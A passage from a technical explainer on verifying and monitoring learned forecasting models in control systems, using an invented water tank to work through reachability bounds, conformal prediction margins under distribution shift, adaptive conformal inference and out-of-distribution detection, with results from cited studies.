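| 1.2 | 0.26 m | 1.87 m | 11.8 m |

The tank belongs in the middle row because an error in its level neither grows nor shrinks. In a well-damped plant, old errors gradually shrink, so a bound can stay useful for hours. In an unstable plant, such as a chemical reactor close to a runaway reaction, the bound becomes useless within a few steps.

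The shape of the computed set adds to the growth. Suppose an oscillating system turns a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step without enlarging it. If the program encloses each turned square in an upright one, the sides grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ every time. After ten steps, the computed square is 32 times as wide as the true set.

According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods for systems with learned components bounded the neural network's output and passed the result to a separate reachability tool, and they often produced large over-approximation errors. An interval alone does not record which output belongs to which state. Newer tools, such as NNV, combine the two calculations.

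Equipment that switches on and off increases the number of cases the program must follow. If the tank's level could be anywhere between 2.2 and 2.4 m, the reserve pump may or may not be running, so the program must follow both cases. *Modeling, Translation, and Analysis of Different examples* (2025) models two tanks with four combinations of valve positions, and adding a third tank with its own valve raises the number to eight. If all three valves can change at each of ten steps, there are $8^{10}$ sequences, or about a billion. Programs limit the number by merging similar sets, but the merged set is larger than the sets it replaces.

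Keeping the horizon short is one way to limit the growth. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* does this for a water-tank pump. At each decision, the software computes only whether the plant could leave a region of recoverable states before the next decision. The barrier certificate covers the plant's behaviour after that.

### Six seconds on a 39-bus grid

According to *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026), power systems researchers have mainly used reachable sets for formal verification and for assessing stability after a large disturbance. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues, 2026) applies reachable sets to a standard test grid with 39 buses, five conventional generators and five inverters, the devices that connect wind farms, solar parks and batteries to the grid.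 The model consists of physical equations, with no neural network, and has 22 state variables: three for each generator and two for each of four inverters, minus one reference angle.

The method splits the model into parts that oscillate and parts that do not. It encloses the non-oscillating parts in intervals and the oscillating ones in circles. A circle keeps its shape when it rotates, which avoids the growth that occurs with squares. Damping also stops the radius from growing without limit.

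In one test, the load at two buses changed simultaneously by an uncertain amount within 10% of a central value. The program took 0.096 seconds to compute the range of possible states over a six-second period. Thirty simulations with a much more detailed model took 384 seconds.

The detailed trajectories mostly stayed inside the computed range, but at one inverter the frequency left the range for about a tenth of a second just after the disturbance. Ajeyemi and colleagues had expected this, because their simplified model omits the fast circuit the inverter uses to track the grid's frequency. Their guarantee covers only the simplified model, and the calculation has no term for model error. A tenth of a second is six cycles at 60 Hz, which may be long enough for a fast protective relay to act.

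Thirty random simulations are also a mild test because they were not designed to find the worst case. The simplified model assumes constant voltages, small angle differences between buses and negligible line resistance. A severe fault can violate the first two assumptions at once, so the method is best supported for load changes like those tested.

Formal verification takes much more computation as grids grow, so *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) checks learned stability functions for medium-sized grids empirically.

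### Penalties and enforced constraints

Physics-informed machine learning builds known physical laws into a learned model. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, distinguish hard constraints, such as an exact conservation law, from soft constraints, which are penalty terms during training and cannot support a guarantee.

For the larger tank, a penalty would increase the training error whenever a forecast breaks the water balance. This discourages violations at the training points, but the trained network can still break the balance, especially at inputs unlike those points. To enforce the balance, the engineers can have the network predict only the inflow and outflow, limit both to physically possible values, and calculate the level from the balance equation. Every forecast then satisfies the balance, whatever the network's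 weights are.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) shows the weakness of using penalties to enforce a safety limit, in this case on a simulated chemical reactor that must stay below 480 K. The learning program controlled the reactor rather than monitoring it, and received a penalty of 100,000 each time the temperature exceeded the limit. In both trials of a standard learning algorithm, the temperature still exceeded the limit at least once during training.

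Some designs that appear to enforce a property rely on a penalty for part of it. Drgoňa and colleagues describe a learned model that multiplies the state by a matrix at each step and is stable if the matrix shrinks every state. The matrix is a product of three others. Limiting the middle one works only if the outer two are orthogonal, meaning that they do not stretch a state. Developers can enforce orthogonality exactly or encourage it with a penalty. If they use a penalty, they have to check the finished matrix before claiming stability.

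Enforcing physics makes the network's error easier to bound, because the network has less to learn. If the water balance is exact and only evaporation and a small leak are unknown, the engineers need to bound only the error in their combined effect. That effect may depend on two or three inputs, so a grid of a thousand test points can be enough.

The network's errors still matter when the plant changes quickly. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses a learned model within an algorithm that adjusts a simulated reactor's power and is designed to keep temperatures and other quantities within limits at every moment. While the power was changing, errors in the model's predictions caused a fault in one of the constraints.

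An enforced law can also stop holding when the plant is damaged. If a pipe breaks between the larger tank and its outflow meter, the tank loses water that the equation does not count. A network that is only penalised for violating the balance might learn from simulated leaks to forecast a faster fall in the water level, but a network with an enforced balance cannot do so unless the engineers have included a term for the leak.

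## Error margins from conformal prediction and how shift breaks them

A reachability calculation needs a bound on the model's error that holds everywhere in the operating envelope, which engineers may be unable to establish for a network fitted to a worn compressor. Conformal prediction does not need this bound. Engineers measure the network's errors on cases it was not trained on, then add a margin to each forecast large enough to cover most of those errors. They do not need equations for the plant or knowledge of the network's internals, but the guarantee covers only a stated share of cases.

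### The quantile rule

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a widely used version called split conformal prediction, which divides the data into two parts. For the invented tank, it has four steps:

1. The engineers train the network on one part of the data and then leave it unchanged.
2. They run it on 199 calibration cases from the other part. Each case consists of an hour of readings and the level ten minutes later.
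3. They score each case by how far the forecast $N(x_i)$ exceeded the true level $h_i$, so $s_i = N(x_i) - h_i$.
4. They sort the $n$ scores and use the $k$th smallest as the margin $q$, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted share of errors, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 95% coverage, $k$ is 0.95 × 200 = 190. Suppose the 190th smallest score is 0.12 m. Then, with at least 95% probability, the level in a new case will be no lower than the forecast minus 0.12 m. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm at any forecast below 2.12 m.

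Barber and colleagues score the error in both directions, which gives a range around the forecast. The tank's engineers can ignore errors where the forecast is too low, because those cause only false alarms.

With too few calibration cases, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires at least 19 cases for 95% coverage, 99 for 99%, and 499 for 99.8%.

### Why exchangeability gives coverage

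Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, explain the guarantee using ranks. If the new case and the 199 calibration cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 among all 200 scores. It exceeds the margin only if its rank is between 191 and 200, which has probability 10/200, or 5%.

This argument does not depend on how good the network is. A poor network has larger errors and gets a larger margin, perhaps 0.8 m. The monitor then sounds an alarm at any forecast below 2.8 m, so the operators get more false alarms.

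The argument depends on where the calibration cases come from. Forecasts made one minute apart share 59 of their 60 readings from each sensor, so 199 consecutive minutes from a mild morning are not exchangeable with a minute from next August. As in sampled testing, each case should come from a different day or episode.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. If the cases are independent, the true coverage for a particular set of 199 varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. An owner who wants confidence in this particular margin can use a higher rank, such as the 195th smallest score, which gives at least 95% coverage with about 97% confidence. The calculation is the same as for a sampled test that allows four misses.

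### From coverage to missed alarms

With a threshold of 2.12 m, the monitor can miss a fall below 2.0 m only if the forecast is at least 0.12 m too high. Coverage of 95% limits such misses to 5% of all cases, but the monitor could still miss more than 5% of demands. If the cases are ordinary minutes of operation, the limit is worthless, because demands are so rare that a monitor that never sounds would also stay below 5%.

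To limit missed alarms, the engineers have to calibrate on demands, treating each whole episode as one case. An episode's score is the lowest forecast the network issues between ten and five minutes before the level crosses 2.0 m. If the engineers set the alarm threshold at the 190th smallest of 199 such scores, and the monitor sounds at any forecast at or below that threshold, the monitor misses at most 5% of new demands on average.

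Meeting the tank's target miss rate of 0.002 takes at least 499 demands, with the threshold set at the highest score. But the chance that this threshold gives a miss rate of 0.002 or less is only about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 1,497 demands, the same number a sampled test needs if it has no misses. Conformal prediction gives the engineers a way to choose the threshold, but it needs as much data as testing does and relies on the same operational profile.

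### Average coverage and coverage under stress

Suppose that 1% of the tank's cases happen under stress and that the forecast exceeds the true level by more than 0.12 m in every one of them. Coverage under stress is zero. If it is about 96% in the other cases, the overall coverage is

$$0.01 \times 0 + 0.99 \times 0.96 \approx 0.95$$

and the guarantee holds. The engineers would see nothing wrong in the calibration data either. Their 199 cases contain about two stressed ones, and nine scores lie above the margin anyway.

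In a medical example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for everyone under 25. The guarantee covers a randomly chosen patient, but each patient wants to know about their own case. Similarly, plant operators in a heat wave need to know how reliable the predictions are under those conditions, but the guarantee covers only the average across all conditions.

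They would prefer conditional coverage, meaning 95% for every individual input $x$:

$$P(\text{true level within the range} \mid x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

No useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, when inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce ranges of infinite expected length. This is because the calibration data almost never contain exactly the same input as the new case. Unless the engineers assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes, they cannot rule out an entirely different outcome for the new case. For a real tank, the only safe range would run from empty to full, so the alarm would sound all the time. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) likewise describes such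 ranges as trivial.

A weaker requirement is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases. Barber and colleagues show that an overall coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$ is enough. For groups of 1%, that is

$$1 - 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.9995$$

With 99.95% coverage, the true value falls outside the error margin in at most 0.05% of cases. Even if all of those failures fall in the same 1% of cases, the margin fails for at most 5% of that group. But 99.95% coverage requires at least 1,999 calibration cases, and the margin is then the largest prediction error among them or close to it. Barber and colleagues also prove that no method can give a much smaller margin if it has to protect every possible group that makes up 1% of cases. Engineers who want a smaller margin have to decide in advance which groups matter, or make an assumption about how the data will change.

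### Calibration by group

The simplest repair is to calculate a separate margin for each group. If group $g$ has $n_g$ calibration cases, its margin $q_g$ is the score with rank

$$k_g = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n_g+1) \rceil$$

among the scores of that group alone. Coverage is then at least 95% within each group, provided that new cases in the group are exchangeable with the old ones. The tank's engineers might find a margin of 0.10 m in calm weather and 0.35 m at high outflow. The monitor would use a threshold of 2.10 m on most days and switch to 2.35 m when the outflow meter shows more than 2.5 m³ a minute.

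Switching works only if the monitor can identify the new case's group. High outflow is visible in the readings, but a level gauge stuck at 3.0 m may look like an ordinary quiet hour. If the monitor cannot identify a group, the engineers can use the largest margin of any group at all times, which causes more false alarms.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, use groups for systems that can develop in several distinct ways, or modes, such as a car that may turn left, turn right or go straight on at a crossroads. They warn that when a monitor has only one margin, accurate forecasts for common modes can compensate for bad ones in rare modes. Their monitor generates many possible futures with a learned model, sorts them by mode and gives a separately calibrated range for each. In simulated navigation and driving tasks, these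 ranges were much narrower than a single range for all modes. For the tank, operators could see a range of 2.6 to 2.9 m if the supply recovers and another of 1.4 to 1.7 m if it stays off, which would help them much more than a single range of 1.4 to 2.9 m.

The method needs labelled calibration cases for every mode, with at least 19 per mode for 95% coverage. For the tank, most of these would have to come from a simulator. A kind of stress that nobody thought of has no group, just as it would have no stratum in sampled testing.

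### Reweighting for changed inputs

Under covariate shift, the engineers can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. The weight of an input is the ratio of its probability density in use to its density in the calibration data:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

For a new input $x$, the margin is the smallest $q$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha$$

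If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary quantile rule.

Suppose 20 of the 199 calibration cases come from hot afternoons, about 10%, and the engineers expect 40% in the coming summer. Each hot case then has a weight of 4 and each mild one a weight of 0.67. Adding a new hot case brings the total weight to about 203, of which 5%, or about 10, may lie above the margin. The new case uses 4 of that 10, which leaves room for one hot calibration case above the margin but not two. If the highest scores all come from hot afternoons, the margin moves from the 190th smallest score to the 198th.

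Gibbs and Candès credit this repair to Tibshirani and colleagues and name two conditions for it. The relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same, and the engineers must know the density ratio or estimate it very accurately. The second condition is hard to meet for the tank, where $x$ consists of 240 related readings. The engineers could weight by outflow alone, as in the example, if they can justify assuming that nothing else about the inputs changes.

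Reweighting also fails when no calibration cases resemble the new inputs. If no calibration case has an outflow above 2.8 m³ a minute, the ratio for such inputs is infinite and there are no scores to give more weight to. A change in the supply controller's setting is worse because it may leave the inputs unchanged. All the weights then stay at 1, and the margin stays at 0.12 m while the errors grow.

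### Robust margins for a bounded shift

Robust conformal prediction does not require the engineers to know what will change, only how large the change can be. One measure of size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, build a monitor on this idea. For a shift with a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$, their formula reduces to a higher rank:

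$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha+\varepsilon)(n+1) \rceil$$

In the worst case, the whole shift moves probability from cases inside the margin to cases outside it. The engineers guard against this by aiming for an error rate of $\alpha-\varepsilon$ in the calibration data. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the tank's margin is the 196th smallest score instead of the 190th. The number of calibration cases must be at least

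$$n \ge \frac{1-\alpha+\varepsilon}{\alpha-\varepsilon}$$

For the tank's 5% error rate, a finite margin requires at least 49 cases at $\varepsilon = 0.03$, 99 at 0.04 and 999 at 0.049. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.05, the margin is infinite however many cases there are.

That limit excludes most stress conditions. Suppose stressed cases differ clearly from calm ones and make up 1% of the calibration data but 10% of cases in a drought year. The distance is then 0.09. During the emergency, when every case is stressed, the distance is close to 1. Robust margins therefore suit mild changes, such as a slightly noisier gauge or a simulator that differs a little from the plant.

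Zhao and colleagues tested the method on shifts of this kind. In a simple example based on a simulated F-16, they raised the standard deviation of random noise in the height from 3 to 3.5 feet. They aimed for 80% coverage, with $\varepsilon = 0.142$ and 2,000 calibration runs. For the safety property as a whole, the robust margin reached 80% but the ordinary one did not. Even this modest change in noise would be too large for a monitor that needs 95%. In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box from a starting area that had moved by one centimetre in each direction, which gave an estimated shift of 0.051.

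In both tests, Zhao and colleagues estimated the size of the shift from hundreds of runs under the new conditions. An owner preparing for a first severe drought has no such runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating $\varepsilon$ as a tuning parameter, but the guarantee then holds only if the chosen value is large enough.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) estimates the distance between calibration errors and later errors for two simulated cars. When conditions had not changed, the distance was 0.142 for the first car and 0.159 for the second. When they had, it rose to as much as 0.454. All of these estimates exceed the monitor's target error of 0.1, so no robust margin was possible. The first car had only about sixty calibration cases. Estimates from so few cases tend to be too high, so part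 of the apparent shift may be noise, and an owner with as little data would face the same uncertainty.

### One margin for a whole forecast period

Zhao and colleagues' monitor checks a property written in signal temporal logic, the notation for values and times introduced earlier with reachability. Its score is the predicted robustness value minus the true one. If the predicted value exceeds the margin, the system will satisfy the property with at least the stated probability. The monitor needs only one margin, however many moments the property covers, but it does not show what is about to go wrong.

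They also offer a version that bounds the forecast at each moment, so that operators can see when trouble will start. For the tank, ten separate 95% margins for the next ten minutes would not be enough, because each can fail in 5% of cases, so at least one could fail in up to half of all cases. An earlier method, by some of the same researchers, divided the permitted failure rate by the number of moments, which makes every margin much wider. Zhao and colleagues instead divide each forecast error by the largest error seen at that moment in separate data, and use the largest ratio as the score. One margin on this score then covers all ten minutes together in 95% of cases.

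### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès make no assumption about the shift at all. Their method adjusts the margin during operation according to recent errors. At each step $t$ it uses its own error level $\alpha_t$ in the quantile rule, and then updates it:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if not, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.05 and a step size of 0.005, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475 and widens the margin. A success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.00025 and narrows the margin slightly. It therefore takes 19 successes to offset one error, which keeps the long-run error rate near 5%.

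The proof takes only a few lines. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the margin is infinite, so no error can occur and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it rises above 1, every case counts as an error and it falls again. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and rearranging the sum gives

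$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

This bound holds for any sequence of data, including one chosen by an intruder. With $\alpha_1 = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the limit after 1,000 steps is 0.955/5, or about 0.19. Most of that allowance is for too few errors, which would mean the margins are wider than necessary. The same calculation shows that the number of errors can exceed 5% of the steps by at most $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 11.

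| Forecasts since the start | Time at one a minute | Limit on the difference from 5% | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 19.1 | 100% |
| 60 | 1 hour | 3.2 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 0.19 | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 0.019 | 5.1% |

For the first hour, the general limit on the difference between the two error rates is above 1, so it rules nothing out, because two error rates can never differ by more than 1. The tank's emergencies last about ten minutes, and all ten forecasts made in that time can be wrong without violating the guarantee. Starting from 0.05, the method can make eleven errors in a row before $\alpha_t$ becomes negative. After a long calm period, it may have narrowed the margin until $\alpha_t$ is, say, 0.10, and it can then make 22 errors in a row.

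A larger step size makes the method react faster. With $\gamma = 0.05$, it can make only two errors in a row from the same starting point, but after those two errors the margin becomes infinite and the alarm sounds whatever the forecast is. Gibbs and Candès call this a trade-off between adaptability and stability. They tested the method on stock prices, with a step size of 0.005 and a target of 90%, and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. The adaptive ranges stayed near 90%, while fixed ones failed badly in some periods, including the 2008 financial crisis for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The right average over two years may be enough for a bank, but it doesn't assure the tank's operators of the right forecast in a particular ten minutes.

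The tank's ten-minute forecasts can also be checked only ten minutes after they are made. If the supply fails completely when the level and outflow are normal, the water reaches 2.0 m just as the first forecast made after the failure can be checked, so the method cannot widen the margin in time at any step size.

When a warning prompts operators to open the reserve supply, the level ends up higher than the forecast. The method records this as a success and narrows the margin slightly, even though the operators' action raised the level. An analyst who reads only the plant's log would make the same mistake. The engineers should leave such episodes out of the updates.

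### Adaptive margins with incremental learning

A wide margin compensates for bad forecasts but causes many false alarms. Lin and colleagues therefore combine adaptive conformal prediction with incremental learning, which improves the forecasts under the new conditions. Their monitor forecasts a car's movement over the next five steps and raises an alarm if the predicted distance to an obstacle is less than the required minimum plus the margin. When a forecast is badly wrong, the software saves the readings. It later groups them by similar movement and trains a new forecasting network for each group. During driving, it selects the network whose training data best match the car's recent movement. It also keeps the old network so that its forecasts for ordinary driving don't get worse.

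The monitor was tested on two simulated vehicles. One was a small racing car that steers through a hallway with four right-angle turns, using 21 laser distance measurements. The shifts removed three or five of these measurements or added noise to them. The other was a race car on a two-lane track, trained with one other vehicle and tested with up to five. The target error was 0.1 and the step size was 0.005. The table gives average results over ten trials for the most severe shift of each type.

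| Shift | Measure | Forecast without a margin | Ordinary conformal | Adaptive | Adaptive with incremental learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements missing | Hazards predicted | 48% | 56% | 56% | 94% |
| | Alarms that were correct | 100% | 85% | 92% | 76% |
| Strong noise | Hazards predicted | 79% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| | Alarms that were correct | 97% | 79% | 61% | 79% |
| Up to five other vehicles | Hazards predicted | 82% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
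| | Alarms that were correct | 71% | 67% | 54% | 59% |

The combined monitor also warned early, on average between 4.75 and 4.93 steps ahead out of a possible five.

With five measurements missing, the adaptive margin alone failed to predict 44% of the hazards, no better than the ordinary margin. Yet Lin and colleagues found that its coverage stayed within the theoretical limits under all the shifts they plotted. Coverage can stay within those limits even when many hazards are missed, because it counts every step of a drive and most steps are uneventful. The large improvement in this case came from retraining, which has no guarantee and led to more false alarms.

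Retraining needs examples of the new conditions. Lin and colleagues had 200 simulated drives for each shift of the first car, and for the missing measurements they gave extra weight to drives that ended in a crash. The tank's owner cannot collect supply failures the same way, since these are real emergencies that happen about once every two years. Incremental learning would better suit frequent, harmless changes, such as a new daily pattern of water use.

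The experiments also gave the monitor the exact positions of the car and the obstacles at all times. The missing and noisy measurements affected only the network that steers the car. The equivalent in the tank would be a supply controller with a faulty gauge and a monitor with a perfect one. If the monitor's own gauge sticks at 3.0 m, the method compares each forecast with a false level, finds no error and does not widen the margin.

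### Certified selective prediction

A monitor can also withhold forecasts that are likely to be wrong, which is called selective prediction. The model answers only if a confidence score is high enough, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person or another system. The guarantee covers only the answers it gives. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how much data such a guarantee requires and how shift affects it.

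Their certificate uses the same formula as a sampled test that allows some misses, applied to the answered calibration cases. To certify $J$ groups with at most a $\delta$ chance of issuing any false certificate, the test for each group must reach a confidence of $1-\delta/J$. Priye and colleagues calculate how many answered cases give a good model an 80% chance of passing when the permitted error rate is 10% and $\delta = 0.05$. A single group with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 cases, while fifty such groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. Stress usually raises the error rate towards the limit, so the groups that matter most for safety need the most data.

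The tests of shift used five language models that sort short written requests by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the known categories. Because the data don't come from a plant, the percentages don't indicate how large the effect would be in one, but a plant can undergo the same two kinds of change.

The first change was in how often out-of-scope requests arrived. When they rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of the answers under the old certificate were correct, against a target of 90%. Reweighting the calibration data with the true frequencies raised this to 93.5%, but the models then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated frequencies they answered 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of the answers were correct. For the tank, the equivalent is an ageing supply pump that fails more often. The engineers can estimate the new failure rate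 from maintenance records, but the monitor would have to withhold its forecast more often.

For the second change, Priye and colleagues altered the relation between inputs and outcomes by turning some confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Reweighting by inputs could not help because the input distribution was unchanged. With a change of 5%, fresh labels from the new conditions brought the share of correct answers to 91.3%, while the models answered 51.7% of requests. With a change of 10%, no certificate was possible even with fresh labels.

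Priye and colleagues added a statistical monitor that checked the true answer for 5% of requests, but it detected such a change too slowly to protect users. After 2,000 checks, it had detected a change of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time.

A plant has far fewer outcomes to check. After a technician changes the tank's supply controller, each new label is the outcome of a demand under the new setting. Even a 95% margin, far weaker than the tank's target, requires at least 19 such labels, which would take about 38 years to collect from real demands. The owner can get them sooner from a simulator, but only if someone has told the engineers who run it about the new setting.

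## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back

After a technician changes the tank's supply controller, the plant could take decades to produce enough real demands to recalibrate an error margin. An out-of-distribution detector flags monitor inputs that are unlike the training data, so the plant can switch to a fallback without waiting to learn whether the forecast was right.

Some unfamiliar inputs are easy to catch by comparing them with the envelope's limits, such as a tank outflow of 3.15 m³ a minute when the limit is 3.0. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that a model can also be unreliable inside its intended domain. The training data may hardly cover a region, such as supply failures on the hottest afternoons, or the model may have learned a region badly despite having data there. A detector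 can help where data is sparse, but it is unlikely to help where the model learned badly, because those inputs resemble the training data.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, taking into account how the readings usually vary together:

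$$s(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Suppose the tank's inflow and outflow both average 2.0 m³ a minute, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation between them is 0.95. If both rise to 2.3, the distance is about 1. If the outflow rises to 2.3 while the inflow drops to 1.7, the distance is 6.3, although each reading is still one standard deviation from its average.

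The Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as a single cloud. If the plant draws 2.5 m³ a minute by day and 1.5 by night, a flow of 2.0 gets the lowest score even though it never occurs. A density score avoids this by counting the training cases close to the input, but it works poorly with many readings because hardly any past hour is close to a new one on all 240 readings.

Reconstruction error, the score that NRC staff used for recirculation pumps, is large when an autoencoder fails to reproduce the readings. Engineers can also train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting weights and use the disagreement between their predictions as the score. Five networks that forecast a tank's level might predict between 2.5 and 2.7 m on an ordinary day and between 1.7 and 2.8 m in an unfamiliar situation. But if all five learned from records in which the controller always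 restored the level at 2.4 m, they will agree that the level will recover even when the controller no longer restores it.

The engineers can choose $\tau$ by scoring ordinary hours kept out of training and taking the value that 95% of the scores fall below. The detector then raises false alarms on about 5% of ordinary inputs. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a reconstruction error in a similar way and claims a guaranteed true positive rate. A buyer should check which cases count as positive, because calibration on familiar cases can guarantee only how many familiar cases pass. A guarantee on how many unfamiliar cases the detector flags needs a further assumption about what those cases look like.

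### Results on time series

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Most detectors come from image classification, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes, and many perform much worse on sensor data. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) tested eight standard methods and some variants on 13 time-series datasets, such as handwriting movements and epilepsy recordings. They trained classifiers on half of the classes in each dataset and used the other half as unfamiliar data. Earlier studies often took the unfamiliar data from a different source, which makes detection easier.

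Most methods performed poorly. The more successful ones modelled the values inside the trained network instead of its final confidence. Results also depended heavily on how the classifier was trained. On one data set, the average AUROC across methods was 0.61 when the training data included copies with added noise and 0.76 when it included copies with a distorted scale. An owner therefore can't assume a detector's published score will hold for another plant.

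*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs on simulated control tasks. Two of the tests disrupted the usual correlations, and another changed the scale of the system's dynamics. If the figures are AUROC values, as is usual in such comparisons, no score was best for every change.

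| Score | Correlation break, first test | Correlation break, second test | Scaled dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.835 |
| Density | 0.531 | 0.654 | 0.784 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.807 | 0.907 | 0.843 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.912 | 0.929 | 0.833 |
| Time-series features | 0.836 | 0.787 | 0.917 |

Even an AUROC of 0.9 may be too low for a plant. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC finds only 57% of unfamiliar inputs when it raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. Finding 95% at the same false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.99.

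Evidence from plant data is more limited. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) applies an autoencoder to nuclear data, and *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) reviews a system that detected faults effectively during several kinds of power change. Less encouragingly, NRC staff failed to detect a leaking heat exchanger tube.

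### Testing a window of data

A single reading may look normal even when the past week's readings, taken together, do not. SafeML, a method by Aslansefat and colleagues, therefore compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. During operation, the software collects inputs in a buffer until it has enough for a reliable comparison. It then calculates a statistical distance between the buffer and the training data. If the distance is well above a threshold, an operator can take over.

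One of these distances is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Let $F(v)$ be the share of training readings that are at most $v$, and $F_n(v)$ the same share among the last $n$ readings. The distance is the largest gap between the two:

$$D_n = \max_v\,|F_n(v) - F(v)|$$

With a large training set and independent readings, $D_n$ exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ by chance in 5% of windows. A longer window has a lower threshold, so it can reveal smaller changes, but it takes longer to detect a sudden one because old readings dilute the new ones. If the tank's supply fails, the inflow drops to zero, a value that never occurs in the training data. After $k$ zero readings, $D_n$ is about $k/n$, so it takes about $1.36\sqrt{n}$ of them to reach the threshold.

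| Window at one reading a minute | Threshold | Delay after a supply failure | Smallest lasting shift it can usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.41 | 5 minutes | 1.1 standard deviations |
| 1 hour | 0.18 | 11 minutes | 0.4 standard deviations |
| 2 hours | 0.12 | 15 minutes | 0.3 standard deviations |
| 1 day | 0.04 | 52 minutes | 0.1 standard deviations |

The water reaches 2.0 m ten minutes after the failure. Only the shortest window detects the failure before then, and it uses all of the monitor's five minutes. Checking each reading individually would detect the zero inflow within a minute. Windows are better suited to slow changes, such as a summer of higher outflow, and the engineers can run both checks together.

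The delay can be long in practice. Farhad and colleagues report that one calculation required 120 samples and another 140 for synthetic data on the behaviour of a self-driving car. At one reading a minute, collecting that many samples would take between 2 hours and 2 hours 20 minutes. Consecutive tank readings are also far from independent, so the real false-alarm rate would exceed 5% unless the engineers raise the threshold or space the readings further apart.

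*Keep your Distance* (2022) covers choosing the sample size and the threshold, and *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022) extends SafeML to forecasting models like the tank's. According to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), researchers have applied SafeML to drone inspections of offshore wind turbine blades, and a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, DIN SPEC 92005, cites it. SafeML's statistical distances tend to increase as a classifier's accuracy falls, but this depends on the change showing up in the inputs, and a new controller setting may leave every distance unchanged.

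### Seventy-two false alarms a day

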